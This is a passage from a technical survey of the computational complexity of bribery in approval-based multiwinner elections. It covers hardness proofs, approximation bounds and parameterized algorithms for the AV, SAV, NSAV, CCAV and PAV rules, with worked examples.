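In the example, four voters approve a but not b, two approve b but not a, and three approve both. There are five unknowns, not counting empty deletions. The constraint for a is 7 − x(a, a) − x(ab, a) − x(ab, ab) ≤ 3, and the constraint for b is 5 − x(b, b) − x(ab, b) − x(ab, ab) ≤ 3. Setting x(ab, ab) = 2 and x(a, a) = 2 satisfies both constraints by changing four ballots.

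Each target is missing from A, in A but not in B, or in both, so there are at most 3^|J| unknowns. By Lenstra's theorem, the problem is therefore FPT in the number of targets. The problems with additions only or unrestricted changes are W[1]-hard even with a single target, so they have no such algorithm unless FPT = W[1].

If there are few voters, the algorithm can try every set of ballots to buy, at most 2^n in all. For each set, a flow computation determines whether the attack works. Each bought ballot can send out up to r units of flow, each representing a deleted approval, with at most one going to each target it approves. Each target must receive enough units to make it lose. This makes deletions FPT in the number of voters for every r. Yang has an equally fast algorithm for the other two kinds of change, but only if the distance bound is too large to matter. The attacker then adds every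 candidate outside J to each bought ballot and, if deletions are allowed too, removes every target. With a tighter bound, the attacker has to choose which candidates to add, and Yang leaves open whether those cases are FPT in the number of voters.

All the whole-ballot problems are FPT in the number of candidates. Yang's general method, which also covers the other rules, solves an integer program for every family of committees that could be the set of winners. With ten candidates and five seats, there are 252 possible committees and so up to 2^252 families, far too many to try. AV needs much less work, because it is enough to try each group of k candidates that could finish above all the targets. In the same example, there are at most 126 such groups.

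## Satisfaction approval voting: when each voter's point is shared out

Under SAV, a ballot with t names gives each of them 1/t of a point. If the briber adds a name, the new candidate gains 1/(t + 1) and each of the others loses 1/(t(t + 1)). If the briber deletes a name, the remaining shares rise to 1/(t − 1). Moving an approval from one candidate to another changes only their two scores, because the ballot stays the same length.

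Because of these side effects, adding a single approval can replace an entire committee. In their 2026 paper on robustness, Faliszewski and colleagues describe an election with two voters, each approving k candidates whom the other does not. Every candidate has 1/k points, so all committees tie. If the first voter also approves one of the second voter's candidates, the shares on the first ballot fall to 1/(k + 1), and the second voter's k candidates become the only winning committee. Under AV, a single addition can replace at most one member, and the same is true of a single move under SAV.

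The greedy algorithms for AV treat each rival separately, which doesn't work under SAV. In the nine-voter election, a has 4.83 points, b has 2.17, c has 1.67 and p has 0.33. Deleting a from ballot 4, which approves a and b, gives b another half point, so an attack on one rival can strengthen another. Adding p to a ballot also affects rivals differently. If the ballot has t names, the addition brings p closer by 1/t to each candidate on it, but only by 1/(t + 1) to everyone else. The best ballot to change therefore depends on which rivals p has to catch, and there may be many of them.

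Sometimes the side effects help the briber. To win p one of the two seats, the briber can first delete b and c from ballot 7, which leaves p alone on it with a full point. Deleting b from ballots 4 and 5 and c from ballot 6 then leaves b and c with 0.83 points each. This takes five deletions, compared with seven under AV.

### Sharing out a minus point as well

Net satisfaction approval voting (NSAV), which Kilgour and Marshall proposed in 2012, also lets voters express disapproval. Each voter shares out one point as under SAV and also splits minus one point equally among the candidates they do not approve. In the nine-voter election this gives a 3.33 points, b 0.67, c −0.33 and p −3.67. Under NSAV, adding or deleting one approval on a ballot changes every candidate's score.

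Yang shows how to turn hardness proofs for SAV into proofs for NSAV. For an election with m candidates and n voters, the conversion adds at least n × m² dummy candidates whom nobody approves. Each voter's minus point is then split among so many candidates that no original candidate loses more than 1/m² in total, and the original candidates keep their SAV order.

Yang's argument for this assumes that two different SAV scores always differ by at least 1/(m(m − 1)), which is not always true. With ten candidates, a candidate on ballots of two and five names scores 7/10, and one on ballots of three, four and nine names scores 25/36. The difference is 1/180, which is less than the assumed minimum of 1/90. The hardness proofs are unaffected, because their elections use only a few ballot lengths and the score differences that matter are much larger than 1/m².

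### Getting p elected at no more than twice the lowest cost

Faliszewski and colleagues (2017) find that constructive bribery under SAV is NP-hard whether the briber adds, deletes or moves approvals, with unit or individual prices, and even if all additions or moves must go to p. When approvals can only be added to p, however, a polynomial-time algorithm always finds a successful bribery that costs at most twice as much as the cheapest one.

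The method comes from Elkind and Faliszewski (2010), in *Approximation Algorithms for Campaign Management*, who developed it for shift bribery with ranked ballots and one winner. It needs three conditions:

- No change costs any rival more points than it gives p.
- For any budget, the briber can compute which purchase gives p the most points, in time that may grow with the size of the prices.
- The briber can always carry out two permitted sets of changes together.

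Suppose the cheapest successful bribery costs B and raises p's score by g. Each rival whom p catches loses at most g points, so that rival started at most 2g points ahead. Adding approvals for p never raises a rival's score, so any additions that raise p's score by 2g also succeed.

Spending B in the way that gives p the most points yields at least g points. Spending B again may yield less, because the first round may have used up some of the best ballots. To handle this, Elkind and Faliszewski first consider only the changes that the first round shares with the cheapest bribery, which give p, say, h points. After these changes, the rest of the cheapest bribery would give p another g − h points and succeed, so p is at most 2(g − h) points behind the rivals it has to catch. The rest of the first round gives p at least g − h points. In the second round the briber can still afford the rest of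 the cheapest bribery, so the best purchase again gives at least g − h points. The two rounds therefore close the gap at a total cost of at most 2B. Because B is not known in advance, the algorithm tries all pairs of budgets and keeps the cheapest pair that works.

Additions to p under SAV meet all three conditions. Adding p to a ballot with t names gives p 1/(t + 1) of a point and takes 1/(t(t + 1)) from each of the other candidates on it, which is never more than p gains. What p gains on one ballot does not depend on the other ballots, so finding the best purchase is a knapsack problem. The algorithm goes through the voters one by one and records the most points p can gain for each amount spent. Its running time grows with the prices, so Elkind and Faliszewski round the prices to coarser units to make it polynomial. Any two sets of additions to p can be combined, since the briber skips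 the duplicates.

With unit prices, the best purchase is always to add p to one of the shortest ballots, so a briber who does this until p wins a seat makes at most twice as many additions as necessary. The factor of two can occur. Suppose there is one seat, ten voters approve only r, and twenty others each approve a different candidate. Adding p to r's ten ballots brings r down to five points and p up to five. But all thirty ballots are equally short, and a briber who starts with the other twenty needs all of them before p ties with r at ten points.

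The guarantee also holds when the briber can add approvals for any candidate at unit price. If the briber adds a rival to a ballot that does not approve p, adding p instead is at least as good. If the ballot already approves p, leaving it unchanged is better.

For ranked ballots and one winner, *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* (Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat, 2019) later brought the approximation factor as close to 1 as one likes. Under the Borda rule, the rivals together lose only as many points as p gains, so only a few can be far ahead of p at the end. The algorithm handles those few exactly, then spends a little more to overtake the rest. Adding p to a ballot under SAV has the same property, since the t rivals already on the ballot each lose 1/(t(t + 1)) points, and p gains the total, 1/(t + 1). But the 2019 theorem does not cover approval ballots, and with a committee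 one must also choose which rivals may stay ahead.

### Where the method fails

If each added approval has its own price and can go to any candidate, the briber may find it cheapest to add some unimportant candidate to a ballot. This lowers the scores of the rivals already on the ballot, though p gains nothing. In the 2017 paper, Faliszewski and colleagues use this to reduce Set Cover to the bribery problem. Each set becomes a voter who approves the candidates for its elements, and p wins only if every element candidate loses some points, so the briber has to add names to ballots whose sets together cover all the elements. Like Set Cover, this bribery problem therefore has no constant-factor approximation in polynomial time unless P = NP.

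Deletions violate the same condition. Deleting a rival from a ballot with t names takes 1/t of a point from the rival but gives p only 1/(t(t − 1)), or nothing if p is not on the ballot. Faliszewski and colleagues again rule out any constant-factor approximation. They state the theorem for priced deletions, and their summary of results lists it for unit prices too.

A briber who moves approvals cannot always combine two sets of changes. On the same ballot, one set may move an approval from a to p and the other from b to p, but a ballot can approve p only once. Faliszewski and colleagues show that no constant-factor approximation is possible when all moves must go to p, even at unit prices.

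The proof starts from exact cover by triples, with 3κ elements and 3κ triples. This time the triples are the candidates and the elements are the voters. Each element voter approves the three triples that contain it. There are also N dummy candidates, for a very large N, with enough approvals to fill N seats. Long ballots that approve every triple and every dummy bring each triple candidate to just under κ + 1 points. There are N + 2κ + 1 seats, so p has to catch up with κ of the triple candidates. The budget is 3κ moves.

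Each move on an element voter's ballot gives p a third of a point, so 3κ moves give p exactly κ points. A triple candidate falls just below κ only if it loses the approvals of all three of its element voters. Each of those voters can move only one approval to p, so κ triple candidates can lose all three only if no two of them share an element, which makes them an exact cover. If there is no exact cover, fewer than κ triple candidates fall that far, and the others stay almost a third of a point above κ. All the other ballots have at least N names, so a move on one of them gives p at most 1/N. If N is large enough, the bribery still fails with a hundred times the budget.

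When unit-price moves can go to any candidate, the same paper proves NP-hardness but leaves approximation open, and the question still seems to be unresolved. The follow-up by Kusek and colleagues considers only AV, and the 2026 robustness paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for SAV moves only when the aim is to change the set of winning committees in any way.

The table lists the 2017 results for SAV. "None" means that no constant factor is possible unless P = NP.

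| Permitted change | Prices | Approximation factor | Few candidates | Few voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding to p | Unit or individual | 2 | FPT | FPT |
| Adding to anyone | Unit | 2 | FPT | FPT |
| Adding to anyone | Individual | None | FPT | XP |
| Deleting | Unit or individual | None | FPT | XP |
| Moving to p | Unit | None | FPT | FPT |
| Moving to p | Individual | None | XP | FPT |
| Moving to anyone | Unit | Open | FPT | FPT |
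| Moving to anyone | Individual | None | XP | XP |

The algorithms for few candidates use integer programs over ballot types. With individual prices, they must compute the cheapest way to make a given set of changes on one ballot of a type, on two, and so on. This is easy for additions and deletions. For moves, the cheapest way to make one change can depend on which other moves the briber has already made on those ballots, so Faliszewski and colleagues have only an XP algorithm.

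When there are few voters and each addition or move has unit price, a budget of n or more is always enough, because the briber can make all n voters approve p. With a smaller budget, the briber makes fewer than n changes, so the algorithm needs to consider only n candidates of each type and can try every possibility.

### Keeping candidates out by adding approvals

The destructive problem with single additions can be solved in polynomial time under AV, but Yang proves that it is NP-hard under SAV and NSAV even with one seat. The proof again uses exact cover by triples, this time with the elements as candidates.

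Two copies of the three-by-three grid from the AV proofs, with one triple for each row, column and wrapped diagonal, give 18 elements and 18 triples. Every element is in three triples. There is one candidate for each element, and all 18 are targets. The only other candidate is p. One voter for each triple approves its three elements, and nine more voters approve all 18 element candidates. Each element candidate has 9 × 1/18 + 3 × 1/3 = 1.5 points, and p has none. The attacker may add six approvals.

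If there is one seat and every candidate except p is a target, the destructive goal is the same as the stricter constructive goal of making p the only winner.

Suppose the attacker adds p to the ballots for the three rows of each grid. Each of these six ballots now has four names, so p has 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 points. The six rows cover every element exactly once, so each element candidate loses 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and ends with 1.5 − 1/12, or about 1.42. This is less than p's score, so the attack succeeds.

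If the attacker replaces one of the rows with a column, two elements of that grid are no longer covered. The candidates for those elements keep 1.5 points and tie with p, so the attack fails. Adding p to one of the nine long ballots is worse, because p gains only 1/19 of a point. The other five additions cover at most 15 elements, and p ends with about 1.30 points. So the attack succeeds only if the six changed ballots form an exact cover.

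If a tie were enough for p, additions to any six triple ballots would suffice, so this election could not be used to prove that the weaker constructive goal is hard. Seven additions to triple ballots always work, since they give p 1.75 points. It is hard to decide whether six additions are enough or the attacker needs a seventh, which is consistent with the two-approximation for the constructive problem.

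Adding 27 × 19² = 9,747 dummy candidates turns this into an NSAV election. The minus points then lower each original candidate's score by less than 1/361, so p still wins when the cover is exact, where its lead was 1/12. When the cover is not exact, an element candidate who would have tied with p now finishes slightly ahead, because more voters approve that candidate than p.

### Keeping candidates out by deleting approvals

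Yang's proof for deletions with one seat is similar, but the triple ballots also approve p from the start. With the two grids, 150 ballots approve all the element candidates, so each element candidate has 150/18 + 3/4, or about 9.08 points, and p has 18/4 = 4.5. The attacker may delete 18 approvals. If they delete everyone but p from six triple ballots that form an exact cover, p gains 6 × 3/4 and reaches 9, while each element candidate loses a quarter of a point and falls to about 8.83. If the six ballots missed an element candidate, that candidate would keep its 9.08 points and stay ahead of p.

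The attacker does best to finish one ballot before starting another. As the attacker deletes the three element candidates from a ballot, p's share rises from 1/4 to 1/3, then to 1/2, then to 1, so the third deletion adds six times as much to p's score as the first. An algorithm that always makes the deletion with the largest immediate gain does not account for this when choosing which ballots to start on.

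With many seats, the deletion problem is hard even when the attacker has a single target. Deleting an approval also raises the scores of the other candidates on that ballot, so the attacker's choice of ballots matters. Yang proves that the problem is W[1]-hard in ℓ and k by a reduction from Clique on graphs in which every vertex has the same number of edges.

Let κ be the size of the clique. The committee has κ seats, and the candidates are the target and one candidate for each vertex. For each edge, one voter approves the two endpoints and the target. Other voters each approve three vertex candidates, and the number of these voters is chosen so that the target leads every vertex candidate by (κ² − 2)/6 points. The budget is κ(κ − 1)/2 deletions, the number of edges in the clique. Deleting the target from an edge voter's ballot takes a third of a point from the target and gives each endpoint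 a sixth.

For κ = 6, the target leads by 34/6 and the attacker can make 15 deletions. These take five points from the target, leaving it 4/6 ahead of any vertex candidate whose score has not changed. Six vertex candidates must overtake the target, so each must gain at least 5/6, or 30/6 in total. The 15 deletions produce exactly 30/6, so all of the gain must go to those six vertices. The 15 edges therefore all join pairs of those vertices, and the six form a clique.

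### Whole ballots and small parameters

The same difficulties arise when the attacker pays per ballot. Under SAV, for distance bounds r ≥ 1, adding approvals with one seat is NP-hard and deleting approvals with a single target is W[1]-hard in ℓ and k. Both problems are polynomial under AV. Deleting approvals with one seat is NP-hard under SAV for r ≥ 3. If any change is allowed, the one-seat problem is NP-hard for r ≥ 4 and the single-target problem is W[1]-hard for r ≥ 1.

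A three-by-three grid of nine targets illustrates the deletion proof for one seat. Nine voters each approve one row, column or diagonal, which gives every target one point. A tenth voter approves four outsiders, giving each a quarter of a point. The attacker may change four ballots, deleting up to three names from each. They cut the tenth ballot down to one outsider, who then has one point, and empty the three row ballots, which leaves every target with two thirds of a point. If the three emptied ballots missed a target, that target would still have one point and tie with the outsider.

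All these destructive problems are FPT in the number of candidates under both SAV and NSAV, by the same integer programs over ballot types that Yang uses for AV. The deletion problems are W[1]-hard even for one target. Yang leaves open whether the destructive problems are FPT in the number of voters under either rule.

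## Chamberlin–Courant and proportional approval voting: hard before any vote is changed

Finding a winning committee is quick under AV and SAV, where the attacker's difficulty is choosing which ballots to change, but it is NP-hard under CCAV and PAV. Under these two rules, even an attacker with a budget of zero, who only wants to know whether the existing ballots already give the desired result, faces a hard problem.

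The nine-voter election is too small to show this, since it has only six committees to compare. Under CCAV, every voter except voter 2, who approves b and c, approves a or p. Adding p to ballot 2 brings {a, p} to nine voters, level with {a, b} and {a, c}, so p needs one added approval. Under PAV, {a, p} has 8 points and must reach the 10.5 of {a, b}. Adding p to ballot 2 gives it one point. The other seven voters who do not approve p all approve a, so adding p to one of their ballots gives only half a point. So p needs three of these, for four additions in total. Four additions would bring any other committee containing p to at most 9.5 points.

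The smallest number of changes that wins p a seat depends on the rule:

| Rule | Additions | Deletions | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| CCAV | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PAV | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Under CCAV, the two deletions remove b and c from ballot 2, after which {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, p} each represent eight voters. Under PAV, the briber deletes b from ballots 1, 2 and 7 and c from ballots 2 and 7, and the three committees tie with a score of 8. If the briber instead moves two approvals, from b to p on ballot 2 and from c to p on ballot 1, they tie at 9.5.

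### Counting the votes

The usual hardness proof starts from Independent Set. Each vertex becomes a candidate, and each edge becomes a voter who approves its two endpoints. Further voters, each approving a single candidate, bring every candidate up to the same number of approvals, D. A committee of κ candidates scores κD if no voter approves two of them. Otherwise it scores less, because under both rules a voter's second approved member adds less than one point. So a committee of κ candidates can score κD exactly when the graph has κ independent vertices. *Computational Aspects of Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2014) uses this reduction for PAV, which is therefore hard even when no voter approves more than two candidates.

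Set Cover also reduces to CCAV. If each candidate is treated as the set of voters who approve them, a committee of k candidates gives every voter at least one approved member exactly when the k corresponding sets cover all the voters. Counting under CCAV is therefore W[2]-hard when parameterized by the committee size.

Yang and Wang (2021), in *Parameterized Complexity of Multiwinner Determination*, list further restrictions under which both rules stay hard to compute. Both remain NP-hard when each voter approves at most two candidates and each candidate is approved by at most three voters. Both are also W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of losing candidates, so finding a winning committee can be difficult even when nearly every candidate gets a seat.

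These results concern whether some committee reaches a given score. This problem is in NP because computing a given committee's score takes polynomial time. An attacker instead needs to know whether p belongs to a winning committee. Finding a committee that contains p does not prove this, because another committee may have a higher score.

In *On the complexity of Winner Verification and Candidate Winner for Multiwinner Voting*, Sonar, Dey and Misra (2020) show that deciding whether a given committee wins under CCAV is coNP-complete. A "no" answer has short evidence, namely a rival committee with a higher score. They also show that deciding whether a given candidate belongs to some winning committee is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP. *The Complexity of Learning Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2021) shows that the first problem is also coW[1]-hard when parameterized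 by committee size.

A problem is in Θ₂ᵖ if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it by sending one batch of questions to an imaginary device that answers any NP question instantly. For CCAV with n voters, the algorithm asks, for each score s from 1 to n, whether some committee satisfies at least s voters and whether some committee containing p does. It then compares the highest score that got a "yes" for each of the two questions. In the nine-voter election, it sends 18 questions and finds that the best committee satisfies nine voters and the best committee containing p satisfies eight.

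Sonar and colleagues show that the problem is as hard as any in Θ₂ᵖ by reducing from the question of whether a given vertex belongs to some smallest vertex cover, meaning a smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. They give the detailed proofs for ranked ballots, but a short reduction is enough for approval ballots. It turns each vertex of a graph with N vertices into a candidate and adds N filler candidates, each approved by its own voter, who approves nobody else. For each edge, it adds two voters who approve the edge's endpoints. The committee has N seats.

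If a committee leaves an edge uncovered, it must contain a filler. Replacing the filler with an endpoint of that edge gains at least two voters and loses one, so every winning committee covers every edge. Among committees that cover every edge, those with the fewest vertices have the most fillers and so score highest. A winning committee therefore consists of a smallest vertex cover and fillers. For the path x–y–z, there are three seats and seven voters. The committee of y and two fillers satisfies six voters, and no committee containing x satisfies more than five, so y wins a seat and x does not.

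Sonar and colleagues do not cover PAV, and its exact complexity class does not seem to be settled. Asking all the questions in a single batch is harder for PAV, because its scores are sums of fractions and the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with k. Binary search, which asks one question at a time, finds the best score after polynomially many questions. This puts the problem in Δ₂ᵖ, a class that contains Θ₂ᵖ and may be larger.

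An attacker who finds one winning committee still does not know whether p belongs to another. Janeczko and Faliszewski (2023), in *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting*, show that for both rules it is coNP-hard, and coW[1]-hard when parameterized by k, to decide whether the winning committee is unique. Their proof adds k new vertices to a graph and joins each of them to every old vertex but not to one another. The new vertices form an independent set, so the corresponding election has a second winning committee exactly when the old graph has an independent set of size k. In simulations on synthetic and real data, they also found that ties are surprisingly frequent in elections of small and moderate size, so the difference between belonging to some winning committee and belonging to all of them matters in practice.

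### Yang's theorem for a budget of zero

Yang (2020) proves that destructive bribery under both rules is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the committee size, even with one target, a budget of zero and at most two approvals per ballot. With no budget, the attacker cannot change any votes, so the problem is to decide whether the target p is already outside every winning committee.

The proof for CCAV reduces from Independent Set on a graph in which every vertex has D edges. The candidates are the vertices and p. For each edge, one voter approves its two endpoints. Another D − 1 voters in total approve only p. The number of seats is κ, the size of the independent set sought.

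Suppose the graph has κ independent vertices. No voter approves two of them, so together they satisfy κD voters. A committee containing p has at most κ − 1 vertices, which satisfy at most (κ − 1)D voters, and p adds D − 1. The total is at most κD − 1, so p is in no winning committee.

Now suppose there is no such set, and consider a winning committee that does not contain p. Two of its members must share an edge. If p replaces one of them, the voter for that edge still approves the other, so the committee loses at most D − 1 voters. It gains the D − 1 voters who approve p, so the new committee, which contains p, scores at least as much and also wins.

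A cycle of four vertices gives an election with two seats, four corner candidates and p. Each edge is a voter who approves the corners at its two ends, and a fifth voter approves only p. Two opposite corners satisfy all four edge voters. A corner and p satisfy three voters, two through the corner and one through p. So p loses, and a destructive attacker achieves the goal without changing the election.

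In the complete graph on four vertices, each vertex has three edges. There are six edge voters and two voters for p. Any two vertices share an edge, so together they satisfy 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 voters. A vertex and p together also satisfy 3 + 2 = 5, so p ties for a seat, and the attacker needs at least one change.

The same ballots do not work for PAV, because the voter who approves both corners adds an extra half point. In the complete graph, two corners score 5.5 and a corner with p still scores 5. Yang therefore uses two voters for each edge and 2D − 1 voters for p. If p replaces a vertex that shares an edge with another member, the committee now loses at most 2(D − 1) points from the vertex's other edges and two half points from the shared one. That is at most 2D − 1 points, the number p adds. In the complete graph, two corners score 6 + 6 − 1 = 11 and a corner with p scores 6 + 5 = 11. In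 the four-cycle, opposite corners score 8 and a corner with p scores 4 + 3 = 7.

Because the attacker makes no changes, the theorem covers additions, deletions and all the whole-ballot operations, whatever the distance bound. With no budget, the constructive problem is the opposite question, whether p is in some winning committee, so it is hard too.

Trying every committee is still feasible when k is small. With 100 candidates and three seats there are only 161,700 committees. But by Yang's theorem, the exponent of the input size in any algorithm's running time must grow with k unless FPT = W[1].

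### Why approximation does not help

As with priced moves under AV, hardness at a budget of zero also rules out approximation, because an approximation algorithm would have to find a free attack whenever one exists. Under either rule and for either goal, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the cheapest attack within any factor, even one that grows with the size of the election, unless P = NP.

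This argument alone does not rule out an algorithm that uses a few more changes than necessary, since a few changes are enough to break a tie. Copying voters rules it out. Under CCAV, let each edge have ten voters instead of one and let p have 10D − 1. In the four-cycle, opposite corners now satisfy 40 voters and a corner with p satisfies 39, so the destructive attacker still needs no changes. In the complete graph, two corners satisfy 50 voters and a corner with p satisfies 59. Adding or deleting one approval changes any committee's score by at most one, so the attacker needs at least ten changes there. An algorithm that never exceeded the minimum by more than nine changes could tell the two cases apart. With more copies, the same construction rules out any other fixed excess, and it works for PAV with twice as many edge voters.

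### Who can run the rule

The attacker in Yang's theorem changes nothing, so the only difficulty is computing the rule's outcome. The election authority must also compute that outcome to announce a result, and if it can, so can an attacker with the same software and ballots.

An authority would normally compute the result with an integer programming solver. For CCAV, the program has a variable for each candidate, equal to 1 if that candidate gets a seat and 0 otherwise, and a variable for each voter, equal to 1 if the voter approves some committee member and 0 otherwise. The candidates' variables must add up to k, and a voter's variable can't exceed the sum of the variables of the candidates the voter approves. The program maximises the sum of the voters' variables. To find out whether p belongs to a winning committee, the authority solves the program again with p's variable fixed at 1 and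 checks whether the maximum score stays the same.

Under CCAV, the difference between the scores from these two runs is also the exact cost of getting p elected by adding approvals at unit price. In the nine-voter election, it is 9 − 8 = 1. The briber can't pay less, because an added approval never lowers the score of a rival committee and raises that of any committee with p by at most one. This amount is always enough, because the briber can take the best committee that contains p and add p to the ballots of that many voters who approve none of its members.

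For other attacks, the briber needs more than a recount. Under PAV, the score difference in the example is 2.5, but the briber needs four additions. A similar program finds the number of additions needed if only p may gain approvals, because the rival committees then keep their scores. The program needs one extra unknown for each ballot the briber might change. Deletions are harder to plan because the briber has to lower the score of every rival committee, and one run of the program finds only the best one. A briber with a small budget can still try every possibility. The nine ballots contain 17 approvals, so there are 17 single deletions and 136 pairs to check, each with a recount.

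An authority that cannot find the exact winner may announce the best committee it has found, or use versions of these rules that fill one seat at a time and always reach at least about 63% of the best score. The procedure it uses is then the real voting rule, so the attacker has to influence that procedure, and Yang's theorem no longer applies.

Researchers differ on how serious a defect the hardness is. *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations* (2026) describes NP-hardness as the one significant practical drawback of nearly all rules in a family that includes AV, CCAV and PAV. Lackner and Skowron warn against concluding that such rules are impractical, because that depends on how large an election can be before the count becomes too slow. If an election can be counted quickly enough, that also helps its attackers, so hardness protects least in the elections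 where people would actually use the rule.

The informative cases for bribery are therefore those in which the winners can be computed efficiently. Yang and Wang show that CCAV winners can be computed in polynomial time if no candidate has more than two supporters. Each candidate is then an edge joining two voters, and choosing k edges that touch as many voters as possible is a matching problem. For PAV, they solve only special cases, such as the one where each voter also approves at most two candidates. Lassota (2026), in *Algorithms for Structured Elections under Thiele Voting Rules*, solves the two-supporter case for PAV without that limit on ballots. She also proves that PAV is FPT for the total score of the winning committee, another question Yang and Wang had left open, and for certain parameters when each candidate's supporters are consecutive in some order of the voters.

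For CCAV, the limit of two supporters per candidate also makes the zero-budget attack easy. An algorithm can find the best committee containing p by giving p a seat, removing p's supporters and filling the other seats from the remaining election, where each candidate still has at most two supporters. But once the attacker adds approvals, some candidates may have more than two supporters, and the method then fails. Limits on the number of candidates or voters are more useful because bribery does not change either number.

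### Few candidates

If there are few candidates, one can list all the committees and then choose the changes with the integer program over ballot types, where the unknown x(A, B) is the number of voters whose ballot changes from A to B. This works for both rules and both goals.

If the attack can only add approvals, B must contain A, and if it can only delete them, B must be a subset of A. If it can change whole ballots, each changed ballot costs one unit, and the program omits any x(A, B) where A and B differ on more than r candidates.

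A constructive attacker needs some committee W that contains p to score at least as much as every other committee. Let s(B, W) be what a voter with ballot B adds to the score of W. For each other committee W′, the sum of x(A, B) × (s(B, W) − s(B, W′)) over all A and B must be at least 0. Each committee containing p has its own program, so the nine-voter election has three. If the briber may only add p to ballots, let y(A) be the number of ballots of type A that the briber changes. Under PAV, the main constraint in the program for {a, p} is 8 + y(bc) + ½(y(abc) + y(a) + y(ab) + y(ac)) ≥ 10.5. Only one voter submitted bc, so y(bc) is at most 1 and the other four variables must add up to at least 3. One solution is y(bc) = 1 and y(a) = 3, which adds p to ballots 2, 3, 8 and 9. Under CCAV, the constraint is 8 + y(bc) ≥ 9.

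A destructive attacker can choose a committee W that contains no target and try to make it score strictly more than every committee that contains one. If W does, no winning committee contains a target. Conversely, if no winning committee contains a target, any winning committee can serve as W. For PAV, multiplying all scores by a common multiple of 1, 2, ..., k makes them whole numbers, so "strictly more" becomes "at least one more".

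In the nine-voter election, a destructive attacker who wants to exclude b can choose W = {a, c} and delete b from ballot 2. Under PAV, the score of {a, b} falls from 10.5 to 9.5, while {a, c} stays at 10. Under CCAV, {a, b} ends with 8 and {a, c} with 9. One deletion is enough under both rules, although it leaves b with as many approvals as c.

This takes far fewer programs than Yang's method of trying every family of winning committees. With ten candidates, five seats and one target, there are 126 choices for W, and each program compares W with the 126 committees that contain the target.

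All of these problems are FPT in the number of candidates, by Lenstra's theorem. Faliszewski and colleagues extend the constructive result to additions and deletions with individual prices. For moves with individual prices, they have only an XP algorithm, as under SAV.

### Few voters

If there are few voters and many candidates, the attacker can't list the committees, but many candidates will have the same type, meaning the same set of supporters. Computing a winner is FPT in the number of voters n for both rules. For CCAV, Yang and Wang give an algorithm with running time exponential only in n, improving on an earlier one that took about n^n steps. For PAV, one can use an integer program with one variable for the number of committee members of each of the at most 2^n types, and one for each voter's contribution to the score. The committee members a voter approves add 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so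 on to that contribution. Because these amounts decrease, k linear inequalities per voter are enough to limit the contribution to its correct value.

If the briber may add approvals only for p, it is enough to try every group of voters and compute the winner each time, even with individual prices. The argument used for SAV also works for additions and moves at unit prices, because the briber never needs more than n changes.

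Deletions, and priced additions for any candidate, have no such limit on the number of changes. For CCAV, Faliszewski and colleagues solve both using the fact that a second committee member with the same supporters adds nothing, so it matters only which types exist, not how many candidates have each. Their algorithm guesses which types will exist after the bribery and which of them p will have, and checks whether some winning committee includes p's type. It must then find the cheapest way to produce exactly these types.

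This is a minimum-cost flow problem. Each candidate sends one unit of flow to one of the guessed types, at the price of the approvals it must gain or lose to get that type. If only deletions are allowed, a candidate has no link to a type that would give it new supporters. Each guessed type must receive at least one unit, so that some candidate has that type after the bribery, and p's unit must go to the type guessed for p. Each candidate's price for reaching a type does not depend on the other candidates, so the minimum-cost flow gives the cheapest bribery.

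In the nine-voter election, a's supporters are voters 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9; b's are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7; c's are 1, 2, 6 and 7; and p's only supporter is voter 7. For a briber who deletes approvals, one good guess is to keep the types of a and p and remove voter 2 from the types of b and c. The flow then has cost two. With these types, a and p together satisfy eight voters, and no pair of candidates satisfies more.

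If there are more seats than voters, every candidate p is in some winning committee, because a committee can include an approved candidate of each voter and still have a seat left for p. Faliszewski and colleagues wrongly apply this shortcut when the numbers are equal too. If one voter approves only x, another approves only y, and there are two seats, then the only winning committee is {x, y}, which excludes p. The flow method handles this case, so the theorem still holds.

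The algorithm is only of theoretical interest. With four voters there are 16 possible types and 65,536 sets of types to guess. With five voters there are about four billion sets, and with nine there are about 10^154.

The method does not carry over directly to PAV, because the number of candidates of each type matters. Suppose there are two seats, three voters approve only x, and a fourth approves only y. Then x and y win. If a candidate z with the same three supporters as x is added, x and z score 3 + 3/2 = 4.5 while x and y score 4, so y loses its seat. Under CCAV, x and y still satisfy four voters, while x and z satisfy only three.

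One could guess the number of candidates of each type as well, but with m candidates this can require up to (m + 1)^(2^n) guesses. That is polynomial for each fixed n, with an exponent that grows with n, so it gives only an XP algorithm. The 2017 results for the constructive problem are as follows:

| Permitted change | Prices | Few candidates, both rules | Few voters, CCAV | Few voters, PAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
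| Adding to p | Unit or individual | FPT | FPT | FPT |
| Adding to anyone | Unit | FPT | FPT | FPT |
| Adding to anyone | Individual | FPT | FPT | XP |
| Deleting | Unit or individual | FPT | FPT | XP |
| Moving to p | Unit | FPT | FPT | FPT |
| Moving to p | Individual | XP | FPT | FPT |
| Moving to anyone | Unit | FPT | FPT | FPT |
| Moving to anyone | Individual | XP | XP | XP |

Faliszewski and colleagues strongly believe that new proof techniques would turn all the XP entries into FPT ones. None of these entries proves hardness, so the table gives no reason to think that PAV is safer from bribery than CCAV when there are few voters.

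For the destructive problem, Yang's algorithms that are FPT in the number of voters cover only AV, and in 2020 he listed most other cases as open. No later paper seems to have settled them as a group, but the flow method settles some of them for CCAV. After guessing which types will exist, the algorithm determines which of them belong to some winning committee. It removes every link from a target to one of those types and computes the cheapest flow as before. The attack succeeds if the flow for some guess costs at most ℓ. Destructive bribery by adding or deleting single approvals under CCAV is therefore FPT in the number of voters, for any number of targets and any prices. If there are more seats than voters, the attack is impossible, because every candidate is in some winning committee.

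The same network works for whole-ballot changes without a distance bound. The algorithm also guesses which ballots the attacker buys, among at most 2^n possibilities, and lets each candidate gain or lose supporters only among those voters, at no further cost. A distance bound r allows only r changes in total on each bought ballot, so the candidates' changes are no longer independent, and the flow does not account for this limit. Those cases still seem to be open under CCAV. Under PAV, guessing the number of candidates of each type again gives an XP algorithm for single additions and deletions, and whether an FPT algorithm exists seems to be open too.

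## Greedy versions of the two rules: how one approval can change every later round

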